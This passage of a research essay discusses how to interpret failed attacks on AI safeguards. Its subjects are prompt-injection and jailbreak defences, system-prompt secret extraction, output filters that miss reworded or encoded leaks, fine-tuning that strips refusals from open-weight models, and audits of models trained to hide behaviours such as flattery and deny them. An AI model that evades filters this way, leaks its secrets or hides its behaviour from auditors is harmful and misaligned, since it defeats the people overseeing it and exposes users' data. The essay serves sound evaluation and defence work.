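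All of this assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 200 attempts were ten ideas in 20 wordings each. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics that divides the number of attempts by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ is the correlation within it. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the 200 attempts count as only about 69 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 4.3%. If the wording made no difference, the 200 attempts amount to ten trials, and the bound is 26%.

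The rule of three does not apply to an attacker who adapts. It covers only further attempts of the kind already tried, whereas an adaptive attacker uses each failure to choose something different. There may also be no meaningful success rate per attempt, because someone who finds a successful attack can use it again. Kaur therefore counts a whole adaptive campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends 100 prompts, each in light of the last reply. If the imaginary paper's 200 attempts were a single campaign, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such campaign succeeds is 95%, which is too high to be useful.

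A failed adaptive attack can still be good evidence of robustness. If a campaign would beat an unsafe system 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, one failure provides as much evidence that the system is acceptable as about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list with no harmful responses. This assumes the list is used to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. But the strength of the evidence depends on the strength of the campaign, which researchers can't measure by counting prompts and have to measure another way.

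Running the whole campaign again also helps, because the results depend heavily on chance. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran an automated attack three times on the same undefended model, changing only the random seed. The correlation between runs in which harmful behaviours the attack elicited averaged 0.62, where 1 would mean identical results. When the grader judged the same responses twice, the correlation was 0.93, so most of the variation came from the attack. An attack that failed to elicit a behaviour in one run could easily succeed in the next, though the runs were far from independent. Single responses vary too. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) collected ten responses to each jailbreak prompt, and for nearly one prompt in five the judge's scores ranged from the lowest possible to the highest.

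### Planting a weakness

Researchers working on image classifiers developed a direct way to measure an attack's strength. An image classifier assigns a label such as "cat", and the attacker tries to change the label by altering the pixels by at most a small amount, $\epsilon$. An altered image that changes the label is called an adversarial example. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) compares a paper proposing a defence to a long mathematical proof. A referee can refute the proof by finding a mistake on line 9, without showing that the theorem is false. Similarly, a critic should be able to reject an evaluation without breaking the defence.

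Their binarization test does this by planting a weakness and checking whether the original attack finds it.

1. The tester takes a clean image and makes many randomly altered copies. Some stay well inside the limit $\epsilon$, and others lie exactly on it.
2. The tester runs all the copies through the defended network up to its last layer and records the numbers that come out. This keeps nearly all of the defence as it was.
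3. The tester trains a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If it does so perfectly, every copy on the limit is an adversarial example for the clean image. If it doesn't, the tester skips the image.
4. The tester runs the original attack on the modified network. The share of images for which it finds an adversarial example is the test score, and the pass mark is 0.95.
5. The tester gives random search about as many tries as the attack had. If random search does almost as well, the planted weakness was too easy to find and the score means little.

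Some defences add a detector that rejects suspicious images. The detector may rarely reject anything in the modified task, so an attack that ignores it could still pass. For these defences, Zimmermann and colleagues also require the attack to pass an inverted test, in which it has to find an altered image that the detector rejects.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, and eleven of the original evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. For one of the remaining two, the original attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues found in the code that part of the network kept changing during the attack. After they fixed this and allowed more steps, the attack scored 100% on the test, and the defended network's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. For the other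 defence, the original attack had ignored the detector. A new attack that accounted for the detector cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

All thirteen defences proved breakable, so all thirteen evaluations were flawed, and the test detected eleven of them. We can't infer from this how common such flaws are in the field. The sample also contained no robust defences, so we can't estimate how often the test would wrongly flag a sound evaluation of one.

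An evaluation must pass the test to be reliable, but two flawed evaluations also passed. In one, the attack worked properly, but the original researchers had given it the wrong goal. It tried to change whatever label the classifier gave, so it sometimes corrected labels that were already wrong. The test couldn't reveal this mistake because its modified network never mislabels a clean image. In the other, random search succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues couldn't make the test any harder.

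More generally, the test score estimates $w$ for the planted weakness, and the defence's own weakness may be harder to find. However, a low score does not count against an attack that succeeds. For four of the defences, the improved attacks failed the binarization test but still greatly reduced the measured robustness.

### Signs that an attack went wrong

Researchers have to adapt a planted weakness to each kind of defence. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, instead look for signs of trouble while an attack is running. Most strong attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a tiny change to the pixels does most to produce a wrong label. The six signs are:

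- The gradient is zero, or the software cannot calculate it.
- The classifier's output jumps about when the image barely changes.
- The attack found an adversarial example along the way but returned a later image that doesn't work.
- The attack was still making progress when it stopped.
- The attack beat a stand-in model but not the real defence.
- The attack fails even with no limit on how much it may change the image.

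Returning the wrong image is a mistake anyone could have missed. Pintor and colleagues found it in versions of a standard attack in the four most widely used software libraries.

They re-examined seven published defences whose evaluations were known or suspected to be weak. Every original evaluation showed at least one warning sign. After they repaired the evaluations, the classifiers' accuracy under attack fell from 32–95% to at most 9%. Two further models, chosen as examples of sound evaluation, showed no warning signs. One had 48% accuracy under attack and the other had 0%, so the absence of warning signs did not indicate that a model was robust.

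Pintor and colleagues then tested six more recent models with a strong automated attack. Even with no limit on how much it could change an image, the attack failed on some of the ten images they tried for each model, and on all ten for one model. They call these evaluations unreliable, which seems fair. But they didn't break the six models, so their warning casts doubt on the attack without showing whether the models are robust. They add that a better attack may exist even when none of the signs appears.

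Several of these checks appear in a simpler form in the earlier guide by Carlini and colleagues. Allowing larger changes to the input should never lower the success rate. With no limit on the changes, the rate should reach 100%, since the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. An attacker who sees the model's internals should do at least as well as one who sees only its answers. Doubling the number of steps should not change the success rate. If it does, the original attack stopped too early. Random search should not find adversarial examples that the attack missed.

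Carlini and colleagues also recommend two positive controls. Researchers should check that their attack succeeds on a similar model without the defence, and they should try any new attack on models that are known to be insecure or that they have deliberately broken. But Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some useless defences would satisfy every item, and they note that one of the strongest defences of the time did not satisfy them all.

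### Positive controls for language models

Some of these checks carry over easily to language models. Researchers can remove the defence and check that the attack works, try the attack on a defence that others have already broken, and plot successes against the number of attempts. Other checks don't carry over. Lifting the limit on pixel changes has no obvious counterpart, because someone writing a jailbreak can usually send any text. It is also much harder to guarantee that a planted weakness exists in a language model than in the image test, where a tester can confirm it by running one altered picture through the network.

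The nearest equivalent for language models concerns audits, in which investigators look for hidden behaviour in a model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to train in the behaviour and two to train the models not to admit to it. They then had an investigator agent, a language model that could question the target and use various tools, try to find the behaviour.

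The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool. Averaged across tools, its success rate ranged from 51.3% on the easiest type of model to 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a benchmark with only one type of model could create false confidence in tools that fail on harder ones.

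These percentages measure $w$, which papers in this field rarely do. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has no hidden behaviour. If an audit with $w = 0.58$ finds nothing, that chance rises to 70%. For the hardest type of model, where $w = 0.222$, it rises to 56%. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the agent ended each run with ten guesses and a run counted as a success if another model judged any of them correct. In a real audit nobody has the answer, so the auditor would have to work out which of the ten guesses to believe. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that such narrowly trained behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely.

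A positive control can be faulty. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before testing an auditing method on them. Under criteria set in advance, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the ordinary model it came from. Only seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues had reported that their training worked in every case, but their main results concern versions built on a larger model, and they used a different measure. Whatever the explanation, an auditor who finds nothing in a model that hardly shows the behaviour hasn't necessarily missed anything, and counting that as a miss would make the audit look weaker than it is.

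An attack on an agent, a model that can use tools and take actions, may never reach it. In *GreyZone*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for automated red-teaming services, which generate attacks and send them to an application. It contains 46 scenarios in ten applications, including an email assistant and an online shop. In each scenario, a separate program checks what happened, such as whether a customer's data went out in an email, instead of relying on the service's own report. Zhou and colleagues stress that a timeout or an undelivered attack is no evidence that the agent resisted. Once one service has caused a verified violation in a scenario, that scenario can serve as a positive control for other services. So far they have reported only two preliminary case studies with a single service, which provide no general detection rates to put into the formula.

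The binarization test planted a weakness in image classifiers and then ran the original attack on them. None of these three projects does this with a working filter or detector. Kaur observes that AI companies routinely build models known to have a dangerous capability, which would serve as controls, but almost never report how often their tests succeed on those models.

### An output filter with no recorded leaks

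Deep, Emmons and colleagues reported an unusually clean failed attack in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026). They put three secrets, including an authentication token, in a chatbot's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). A second language model tried to extract the secrets, sending ten attacks per round and using the results to plan the next round. The researchers tried nine configurations, from no defence to several defences together.

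Four of the defences relied on instructions to the model, such as a rule never to reveal credentials. The attacker caused a critical leak in all four, after 49, 84, 247 and 277 rounds. A fifth defence, which screened users' messages before the model saw them, lasted 39 rounds. An output filter that checked the model's answers for system prompt text had no recorded leaks, either alone or combined with the other defences. Deep and colleagues ran each of these two configurations three times for 500 rounds, and report a total of 15,000 attacks. At 5,000 attacks per run, the six runs total 30,000, so 15,000 appears to be the figure for one configuration.

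These attacks were adaptive, so the campaign is a better unit than the single attack. Three campaigns without a success give a 95% upper bound of 63% on the chance that another would succeed, and six give 39%. The rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.02% per attack for 0 successes in 15,000, but it assumes the attacks were independent. The count of 15,000 therefore adds very little by itself, and the case for the filter has to rest on how good the attacker was.

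On that question, the other five defences look like an ideal positive control. The same attacker beat all of them with the same budget, so we can be fairly confident that it was good at getting this model to reveal its secrets. None of the five had suffered a critical leak after 25 rounds, so several of them might have looked robust in a shorter study.

Getting past the filter is a different task, however, because the filter blocks answers that copy text from the system prompt, so an attacker has to obtain the secret in some other form. The program that scored the attacks also looked for copied text: a secret (ignoring capital letters), the chatbot's name, or seven or more consecutive words of the prompt. An answer that conveyed a secret in reworded or encoded form would have passed the filter but scored zero. The study would therefore have recorded almost none of the leaks that the filter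 let through, however often they happened.

The attacker used the same score to choose which attempts to build on. With the filter in place, every attempt scored zero, including any that had partly worked, so the scores no longer helped it choose. It could still learn from the chatbot's responses, such as which attempts were blocked or deflected. Nguyen and colleagues recommend using separate judges to guide and evaluate an attack where possible, and disclosing when the same judge does both. Here one score did both, and it relied on copied text, as the filter did.

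The study therefore had almost no chance of finding a weakness to disguised leaks. With $w = 0$, the formula leaves the starting probability unchanged, so someone who thought the filter had a 20% chance of withstanding such attacks should still think so.

An extra experiment by Deep and colleagues also weakens the evidence from the combined defences. They removed the output filter, kept everything else and ran 5,000 more attacks. Twenty-three leaked something, but the highest score was 0.10 and a single secret was worth 0.30, so none of them leaked a secret. The other defences had apparently stopped all the secrets in that run, so the filter would have had almost nothing to block. The test of the filter alone was much harder, because the model without any defence leaked its whole system prompt almost at once.

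The breaks do support a narrower conclusion. The attacker could make the model produce exact copies of its secrets, and over thousands of attempts a simple check outside the model stopped those copies, while instructions inside the model did not. This result is useful to a developer and fits the researchers' explanation that a fixed rule applies no matter what an attacker writes. Deep and colleagues acknowledge, in a section on future work, that both their filter and their scoring miss reworded and encoded leaks. In the abstract, they say only that output filtering held. All but one of them list an affiliation with Swept AI, a company that sells this kind of testing.

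A suitable positive control would be to test the attacker on a filter with a known gap, using an independent judge that can recognise a leak through it. If the attacker found the gap, its failure against the real filter would be much stronger evidence of robustness.

### What to report when an attack fails

Readers can estimate $w$ only if the paper reports how many attackers took part, how skilled they were, how long they worked and what they stood to gain. These figures can be less reliable than they look. In the tests of Anthropic's newer filters, Cunningham and colleagues relied on participants to report their own development time, and counted queries only from those who had more than 5% of their queries refused. This rule was meant to exclude people who were using the free access for something else. It is sensible, but a different rule would give a different total.

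The budget needs a stopping point and a reason for stopping there. A plot of the best result so far against the number of attempts shows whether results had levelled off, but a flat line can mislead because later attempts may still succeed. In the study by Deep and colleagues, scores typically stayed low for a long time and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round.

Researchers should also define what they count as one attempt. Kaur gives an example from the documentation for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. The documentation reports harmful responses for four of 328 prompts, but the company had sampled five responses per prompt. Readers can calculate the rate per prompt but not the rate per response, which matters more for estimating how often users would see such an answer. Researchers should also keep a separate count of attacks that never reached the system.

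Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report the settings of each attack and how they chose them. They prefer a short table of varied attacks, each carefully adapted to the defence, to a huge table of similar ones that nobody adapted. Researchers should also report how much work went into adapting the attacks compared with building the defence. If they spent a year building a detector and an afternoon attacking it, they learn little about its robustness from a failed attack.

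A paper should report the success rate on the positive control next to the failure it helps to interpret, describe the known weakness, and give evidence that the weakness was present. "None of 200 attacks succeeded, and the same procedure beat a deliberately weakened detector in 19 of 20 campaigns" is far more informative than its first half alone. The paper should also disclose if the same model or rule guided the attack and judged it.

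Finally, researchers should describe the attempts that came closest to succeeding. Deep and colleagues found that every defence that later broke had already leaked something by round 25, with highest scores between 0.05 and 0.7. A reader who knew this would have been less impressed that none had failed completely by then. For the imaginary detector, the researchers could give the lowest alarm score among the deceptive answers. If the detector raises an alarm at 0.50 and one of those answers scored 0.51, the attackers very nearly succeeded, but a reader couldn't tell that from the figure of 0 in 200.

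## What happened when published defences were tested again

The formula for a failed attack starts from $r$, the probability, before any attack, that a mechanism is robust. Some of the best evidence about $r$ comes from researchers who attacked other teams' published defences.

The first retests were of defences for image classifiers. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten of the methods they tested for detecting adversarial examples. A year later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from the ICLR machine learning conference and broke six completely and one partly. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen of the defences they examined, although the original researchers had tried to use adaptive attacks. Together, these studies broke 30 of 32 defences at least partly. One of the two they did not break was adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained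 on attacks that are continually optimised against it. Nasr and colleagues still describe this as the only form of training against attacks that has given meaningful robustness, and only for the kind of attack used in training.

### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr's team chose 12 recent defences to cover a wide range of techniques. Three add instructions to the prompt (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO), and three train the model on examples of attacks (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign). Four are separate filters (Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor), and two depend on information the attacker isn't supposed to have (Data Sentinel and MELON). RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks. Most of the others target prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make the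 model act against its user's interests.

The researchers used four kinds of attack. The first follows gradients, as attacks on image classifiers do. The second uses reinforcement learning, which trains an attacking model through rewards. The third searches by varying its most promising attempts, and the fourth relies on human attackers. For each defence, the researchers picked the attacks they expected to work best, and they checked the successes by hand to make sure that none merely exploited the scoring.

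The researchers tested human attacks in an online competition with more than 500 participants, $20,000 in prizes and 40 challenges. Participants could watch the agent's actions but didn't know whether a defence was in place. Each challenge was beaten by at least one participant. The researchers could compare people with the automated search in 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them within 800 queries. Together, the participants succeeded in all 29, but that compares up to several hundred people with a single run of the search. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

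The table compares earlier results with those of the new attacks. For the first two defences, the earlier result comes from the original paper. For the other rows, Nasr and colleagues ran both a fixed attack and then their search on Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents use tools to do everyday tasks.

| Defence | Earlier result | Source of the earlier result | Result of the new attack |
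|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSecAlign | 2% attack success | Original paper | 96% |
| Data Sentinel | Almost no attacks missed | Original paper | Bypassed in every case tried |
| No defence | 30% | Fixed attack | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | Fixed attack | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | Fixed attack | 95% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | Fixed attack | 94% |
| Model Armor | 28% | Fixed attack | 90% |
| Protect AI Detector | 15% | Fixed attack | 90% |
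| MELON | 0% | Fixed attack | 89% |
| PIGuard | 0% | Fixed attack | 71% |

MELON and PIGuard best fit the usual account of this study, in which a defence stops every fixed attack but fails against an adaptive one. Spotlighting, PromptGuard and Model Armor did little even against the fixed attack, which succeeded 26–28% of the time with them in place and 30% with no defence.

With no defence, the fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. A team that added a filter to this model and ran only the fixed attack would have measured a success rate of 0%, and could easily have credited the filter. With the various defences in place, the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, below the headline figure of 90%. Nasr's team believe that a larger budget would raise these rates, but they didn't test this.

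On the other benchmarks, the attacks succeeded 96% or 98% of the time against RPO, depending on the method, and every time against StruQ and Circuit Breakers. According to *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), Schwinn and Geisler had already achieved a 100% success rate against both released Circuit Breakers models after making three changes to an attack from the original evaluation. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes an earlier study of prompt injection, from 2025, in which Zhan and colleagues bypassed eight published defences, each more than half the time.

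Nasr and colleagues warn against using their figures to rank the defences. They generally followed each original paper's test procedure, so 98% on one benchmark and 71% on another don't measure the same thing. They also didn't aim to study how hard each defence is to break, though they report how many queries the search needed.

### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

A filter is no use once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter. Users can also fine-tune the model, training it further on examples they choose. A few steps of fine-tuning, each a small update to the weights, can be enough to remove a model's refusals. In 2024, two teams proposed safeguards intended to withstand fine-tuning.

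In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) proposed RepNoise, which tries to scramble a model's internal representation of harmful material. After fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples, the defended model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed TAR, which trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks. They originally claimed that TAR resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and had been tested against 28 adversaries, most of which were fine-tuning attacks with different settings.

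Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, chose to re-examine both defences because the original researchers had clearly defined their threat models and said when their defences would fail. For RepNoise, they used the released model with the original code, data and settings, and their only change was to shuffle the fine-tuning examples. They then ran each attack five times with different random seeds.

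Qi's team reproduced the published figures when they turned the shuffling off, and even with it on, those figures lay within the range of the five runs. But at two of the three learning rates (how far each step moves the weights) in the original main results, the worst of the five runs left the model about as harmful as one that had never had the safeguard. The same problem appeared when they repeated three of the original attacks on TAR. Changing the training software, the fine-tuning settings or the format of the test prompts could also produce very different results.

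An attacker with the weights can repeat an attack and keep the best result, so the average over several runs understates the risk. If each run has an independent 30% chance of removing the safeguard, there is about an 83% chance that at least one of five runs will remove it.

Rosati and colleagues had reported part of this problem themselves. In an appendix, they describe stronger attacks that defeated RepNoise and acknowledge that the outcome was very sensitive to the random seed. With one seed, the safeguard withstood three passes through the data, but with another it failed after a single pass at the same learning rate. They used the standard seed, 42, for all their main results and left out averages over seeds because of this sensitivity, so the main results don't show how much depended on the seed.

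*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) later found the same instability when comparing RepNoise with its own method, BECON, using a score for harmful behaviour after an attack. In one setting, RepNoise scored 15.74, 44.35 and 36.91 with three seeds, while BECON stayed between 24.57 and 27.47. RepNoise beat BECON in the main comparison, which used only the first seed, but lost with the other two.

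Tamirisa and colleagues replied to the criticism of TAR by revising their paper. They now claim resistance to "hundreds of steps" of fine-tuning, use 26 adversaries and repeat each attack with three seeds. In an appendix addressed to Qi's team, they report fixing data contamination and confirm that results vary at 1,000 steps, but maintain that the safeguard holds at 500. In their threat model, they also give 500 steps as an example of a reasonable limit on an attacker's compute. This is a good outcome because the new claim is narrower and other researchers can test it.

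The revised results are still impressive. On multiple-choice questions about expert biological knowledge relevant to weapons, an unprotected model scored 70.5% and guessing would score 25%. The TAR model scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% on average after them, while four other safeguards averaged between 61.3% and 66.0%. However, an average of about 35% could also result from about four attacks that restored all the lost knowledge and 22 that restored none, so Tamirisa's team also report each attack separately. They found that TAR resisted nearly all of them but was less consistent when attacks used certain learning rates or trained only a small number of parameters.

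### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) tried to make such comparisons less dependent on a few settings. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had published defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Two of the nine used harmless training data, because ordinary fine-tuning can weaken safeguards by accident. For each pairing of model and attack, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the selected model might comply with every request but be too damaged to give much help.

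They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a judge that rates answers from 0 to 1 for compliance, specificity and how convincing they are. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. In preliminary tests with fewer settings, two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, resisted attacks no better.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that human readers often disagreed when StrongREJECT judged an answer harmful. That study covered answers to jailbreak prompts, and answers from a model fine-tuned to comply may be easier to judge. The StrongREJECT scores also correlated positively with scores from three other safety tests (0.54 to 0.71). The general finding probably doesn't depend on the judge, but small differences between defences might.

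TAR did somewhat better than the other defences. The released TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's 0.88. But even before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Most of this drop came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format. Some of the apparent safety may therefore come from lost ability, because a less capable model also writes less specific and convincing answers to harmful questions.

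These results don't settle the dispute over TAR's main claim. Tamirisa's team made their strongest claim about removing knowledge, but Hossain and colleagues tested whether models kept refusing harmful requests. They list the lack of tests for safeguards that remove knowledge as a limitation. Tamirisa's team reported much weaker results on refusal, with jailbreaks succeeding 63.9% of the time after tampering, against 72.5% for the ordinary model.

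Hossain's team also reimplemented seven defences, including TAR, and applied each to three models. Most had little effect on harmfulness after an attack, and two of them greatly reduced the abilities of the Llama models. Several of the original teams had designed their defences for weaker attackers, so Hossain's team also ran a gentler attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. They first tuned two of the defences against it. One of these, Booster, cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Under the full attack, the score was still 0.82 or higher for every version of both defences.

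All of this concerns tampering, mostly by fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to fine-tuning is too narrow a goal for open-weight models, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activations with fewer resources and without changing its weights.

### What the record can support

The conclusions about particular defences are firm. MetaSecAlign, for example, doesn't withstand the attacks that Nasr's team used. The original figure of 2% may still be accurate for the fixed attacks that produced it. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* makes this point about its own re-tests, which were harder than the original tests, and calls them "not a correction of the original papers". A re-test refutes the original paper only where that paper claimed more than its own test could support.

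It is much harder to say what share of all published defences would fail, because none of these teams drew a random sample. Tramèr's team chose their thirteen partly for teaching purposes, and Qi and colleagues picked two papers that were unusually clear about their limits. Nasr and colleagues left out a class of defences, including CaMeL, in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted material. They explain that their attack was guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They also point out that these defences suit only some tasks and make agents less useful, which is a fair criticism but doesn't show that the defences can be broken. The finding that all 12 defences failed therefore comes from a sample that excluded some of the defences most likely to hold.

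Publication distorts the record further, because teams that fail to break a defence rarely write a paper about it. Suppose researchers attack 100 defences, half of them breakable, and publish every break but only one in ten failed attempts. The literature would then contain 50 breaks and 5 failed attacks, so 91% of the defences it covers would be broken. A reader who estimated $r$ from this literature would set it at 9%, when the true value is 50%.

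The 2018 study of image classifiers is harder to dismiss on these grounds. Athalye's team tested the nine defences at one conference that claimed robustness against attackers with full access but offered no mathematical guarantee, and broke seven of them at least in part. The sample is small and comes from one year and another kind of model, but the result gives some support to a low value of $r$ for a new defence with no formal guarantee.

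Reports of defences that held are rarer and often rest on weak attacks. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) covers Progent, which controls an agent's use of tools from outside the model. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack adapted to it succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But an attacker who knows about Progent can still use the ordinary attack, so 2.6% understates what such an attacker could achieve, and the adapted attack was probably weak. The paper limits its conclusion to the one defence, one weak model and one family of adaptive attack it tested. The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed also fell, from about 45% to 26%.

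Munirathinam, an independent researcher, re-tested his own detectors. One caught 19 out of 20 attacks at first, but none when the attacker knew how it worked. A second detector also fell from 100% to 0% under an adapted attack, but a combination that included it caught all 20 of the same inputs. That is encouraging, but those inputs exploited a weakness of the second detector alone, and nobody had yet adapted an attack to the combination. Even for inputs of this kind, catching 20 out of 20 is consistent with up to 14% getting through (95% upper bound).

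There is better evidence that the final version of Anthropic's filter held, although Anthropic organised the testing itself and experts had beaten an intermediate version.

### Is a defence broken if it only raises the attacker's cost?

Nasr's team think a defence shouldn't count as robust just because breaking it takes a modest amount of computation. They accept that some security does depend on computation, as in cryptography, where an attack may need more than anyone could supply. But in their view, a defence that a cluster of ordinary GPUs can break in a day offers nothing comparable. This argument is especially strong for open-weight models, because once someone has removed a safeguard, they can publish the altered model and others can use it without repeating the attack.

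Qi and colleagues also concentrate on the worst case, but they concede that RepNoise and TAR may still make attacks harder for some people. They compare such defences to safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it is still accurate if the safe can be opened in an hour. On this view, a safeguard that reliably adds a few days' work could be worth having, provided its developers describe it that way. It could stop people with little skill or patience, and Nasr's team say that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attacks.

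Whether a successful attack refutes a paper therefore depends on what the researchers claimed. An attack that removes TAR after 1,000 steps refutes the original claim about 5,000 steps but not the revised claim about 500. If the additional 500 steps cost only a few dollars, the revised claim can be true but of little practical use to a developer.

A claim that a defence makes attacks take more effort needs its own measurements, and the same defence can add far more effort for some attackers than for others. In the competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode without a defence, and 0.4% succeeded with MELON. The number of submissions per success therefore rose from about 9 to about 250, which would be much more work for someone typing each attempt by hand. For the automated search, the median number of queries before a first success on Gemini 2.5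 Pro rose only from 13 to 20.

The competition figures are a poor measure of how much time and money an attack takes, however. With PromptGuard in place, the success rate on another Gemini model rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter that only blocks inputs can't make the same attacks more successful, so the participants or their submissions must have differed. Shorter attacks also earned more points, which gave participants a reason to keep resubmitting shorter versions of an attack that already worked. A proper study would assign attackers at random to the defended and undefended systems and record the time and money each spent before a first success.

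An evaluation would also have to measure how the defence affects ordinary use. PIGuard resisted the search better than any other defence in the table. In the scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries rose from 13 to 46, which is still very few for an automated attacker. The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%.

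## How boundary conditions are stated

When Tamirisa's team stopped claiming that TAR resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and began claiming "hundreds", they changed a boundary condition. One number of this kind is rarely enough. Anyone who wants to rely on a mechanism, or test it again, needs to know:

- which models the researchers tested, with their sizes and versions
- what access the attackers had, and what budget, in a unit that real attackers might run short of, such as money, queries, expert time or training data
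- which test data and languages the researchers used
- who or what judged the attacks, and how often that judge is wrong about answers of this kind
- what the mechanism costs in normal use, such as false alarms and lost ability, for the same version that the attackers faced
- where the mechanism failed or, if it never did, where the testing stopped

These limits apply jointly. If researchers test a filter in English with human attackers and in French with automated ones, they still know little about human attackers who write in French.

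The last item is ambiguous because "resists up to 500 steps" can mean two things. The researchers may have stopped at 500 steps with the safeguard still working, or they may have continued and seen it fail at 600. Statisticians call the first kind of observation censored. For example, if a patient is alive when a five-year study ends, we know they survived at least five years, but not how much longer they will live.

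A developer should respond differently depending on whether the safeguard failed or the testing stopped. If the safeguard failed at 600 steps, the developer needs another protection against anyone who can run that many. If the testing stopped at 500, the safeguard might fail at 600 or at 600,000, and the developer needs more tests to find out. "We stopped at 500 steps, and the model had not begun to recover" is only a little longer than "resists up to 500 steps", and readers are unlikely to mistake it for a report of failure.

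### Constraints on generality

Psychologists call statements like these constraints on generality statements. In *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, Simons, Shoda and Lindsay (2017) proposed that every paper reporting new research should include one in its discussion section, to identify the target population and defend the choice. They pointed out that few papers in their field identify the population a finding is supposed to apply to, and even fewer justify treating the people, situations and materials in the study as representative of it. Readers are left to assume the broadest possible generalisation.

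A statement in the original paper settles in advance whether a repeat of the study is close enough to count as a direct replication. *Constraints on generality statements are needed to define direct replication* (2018), by the same three psychologists, argues that people often can't settle this afterwards, because they can interpret any difference in procedure in more than one way. *"The Generalizability Crisis" in the human sciences*, a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, says less politely that some authors seem to remember the conditions on their findings only after somebody has failed to replicate them.

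If a safety paper doesn't state the limits of its defence, the researchers who proposed it can always respond to a successful attack by saying they never meant the defence to cover it.

When a paper presents a defence, it is safer to assume that nobody has tested a condition unless the paper lists it. The convention in psychology is different. According to FORRT's *Constraints on Generality (COG)*, an entry in a glossary of research terms, readers should assume that any unlisted condition is irrelevant to whether the effect replicates. This is workable when nobody is trying to make the experiment fail. If a memory study doesn't mention the colour of the room, the colour probably made no difference. The convention transfers badly to defences because attackers look for whatever the researchers overlooked.

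### Why researchers leave limits out

Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022), in *REAL ML*, studied why machine learning papers so seldom discuss their limitations, and built a tool to help researchers identify and report them. (This is Jessie Smith, not the Smith of the deception detector paper.) They first listed common types of limitation, decisions that can lead to them, and questions to ask about each one, and tried these lists on their own papers. They then interviewed 20 machine learning researchers, who each used the latest version of the tool to look for limitations in one of their own papers. Six experts with backgrounds in fields such as psychology and research ethics reviewed the tool. Four more researchers then used a near-final version, without guidance, on papers they were still writing.

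The team revised the tool during development. Participants who saw the types of limitation first tended to fixate on the examples. They thought more freely when they first reviewed the decisions, constraints and surprises in their own project, so the finished tool starts with that review. Users then list the project's limitations, consider what they could have done instead and what different readers need to know, and draft the text. The exercise takes at least an hour and 45 minutes.

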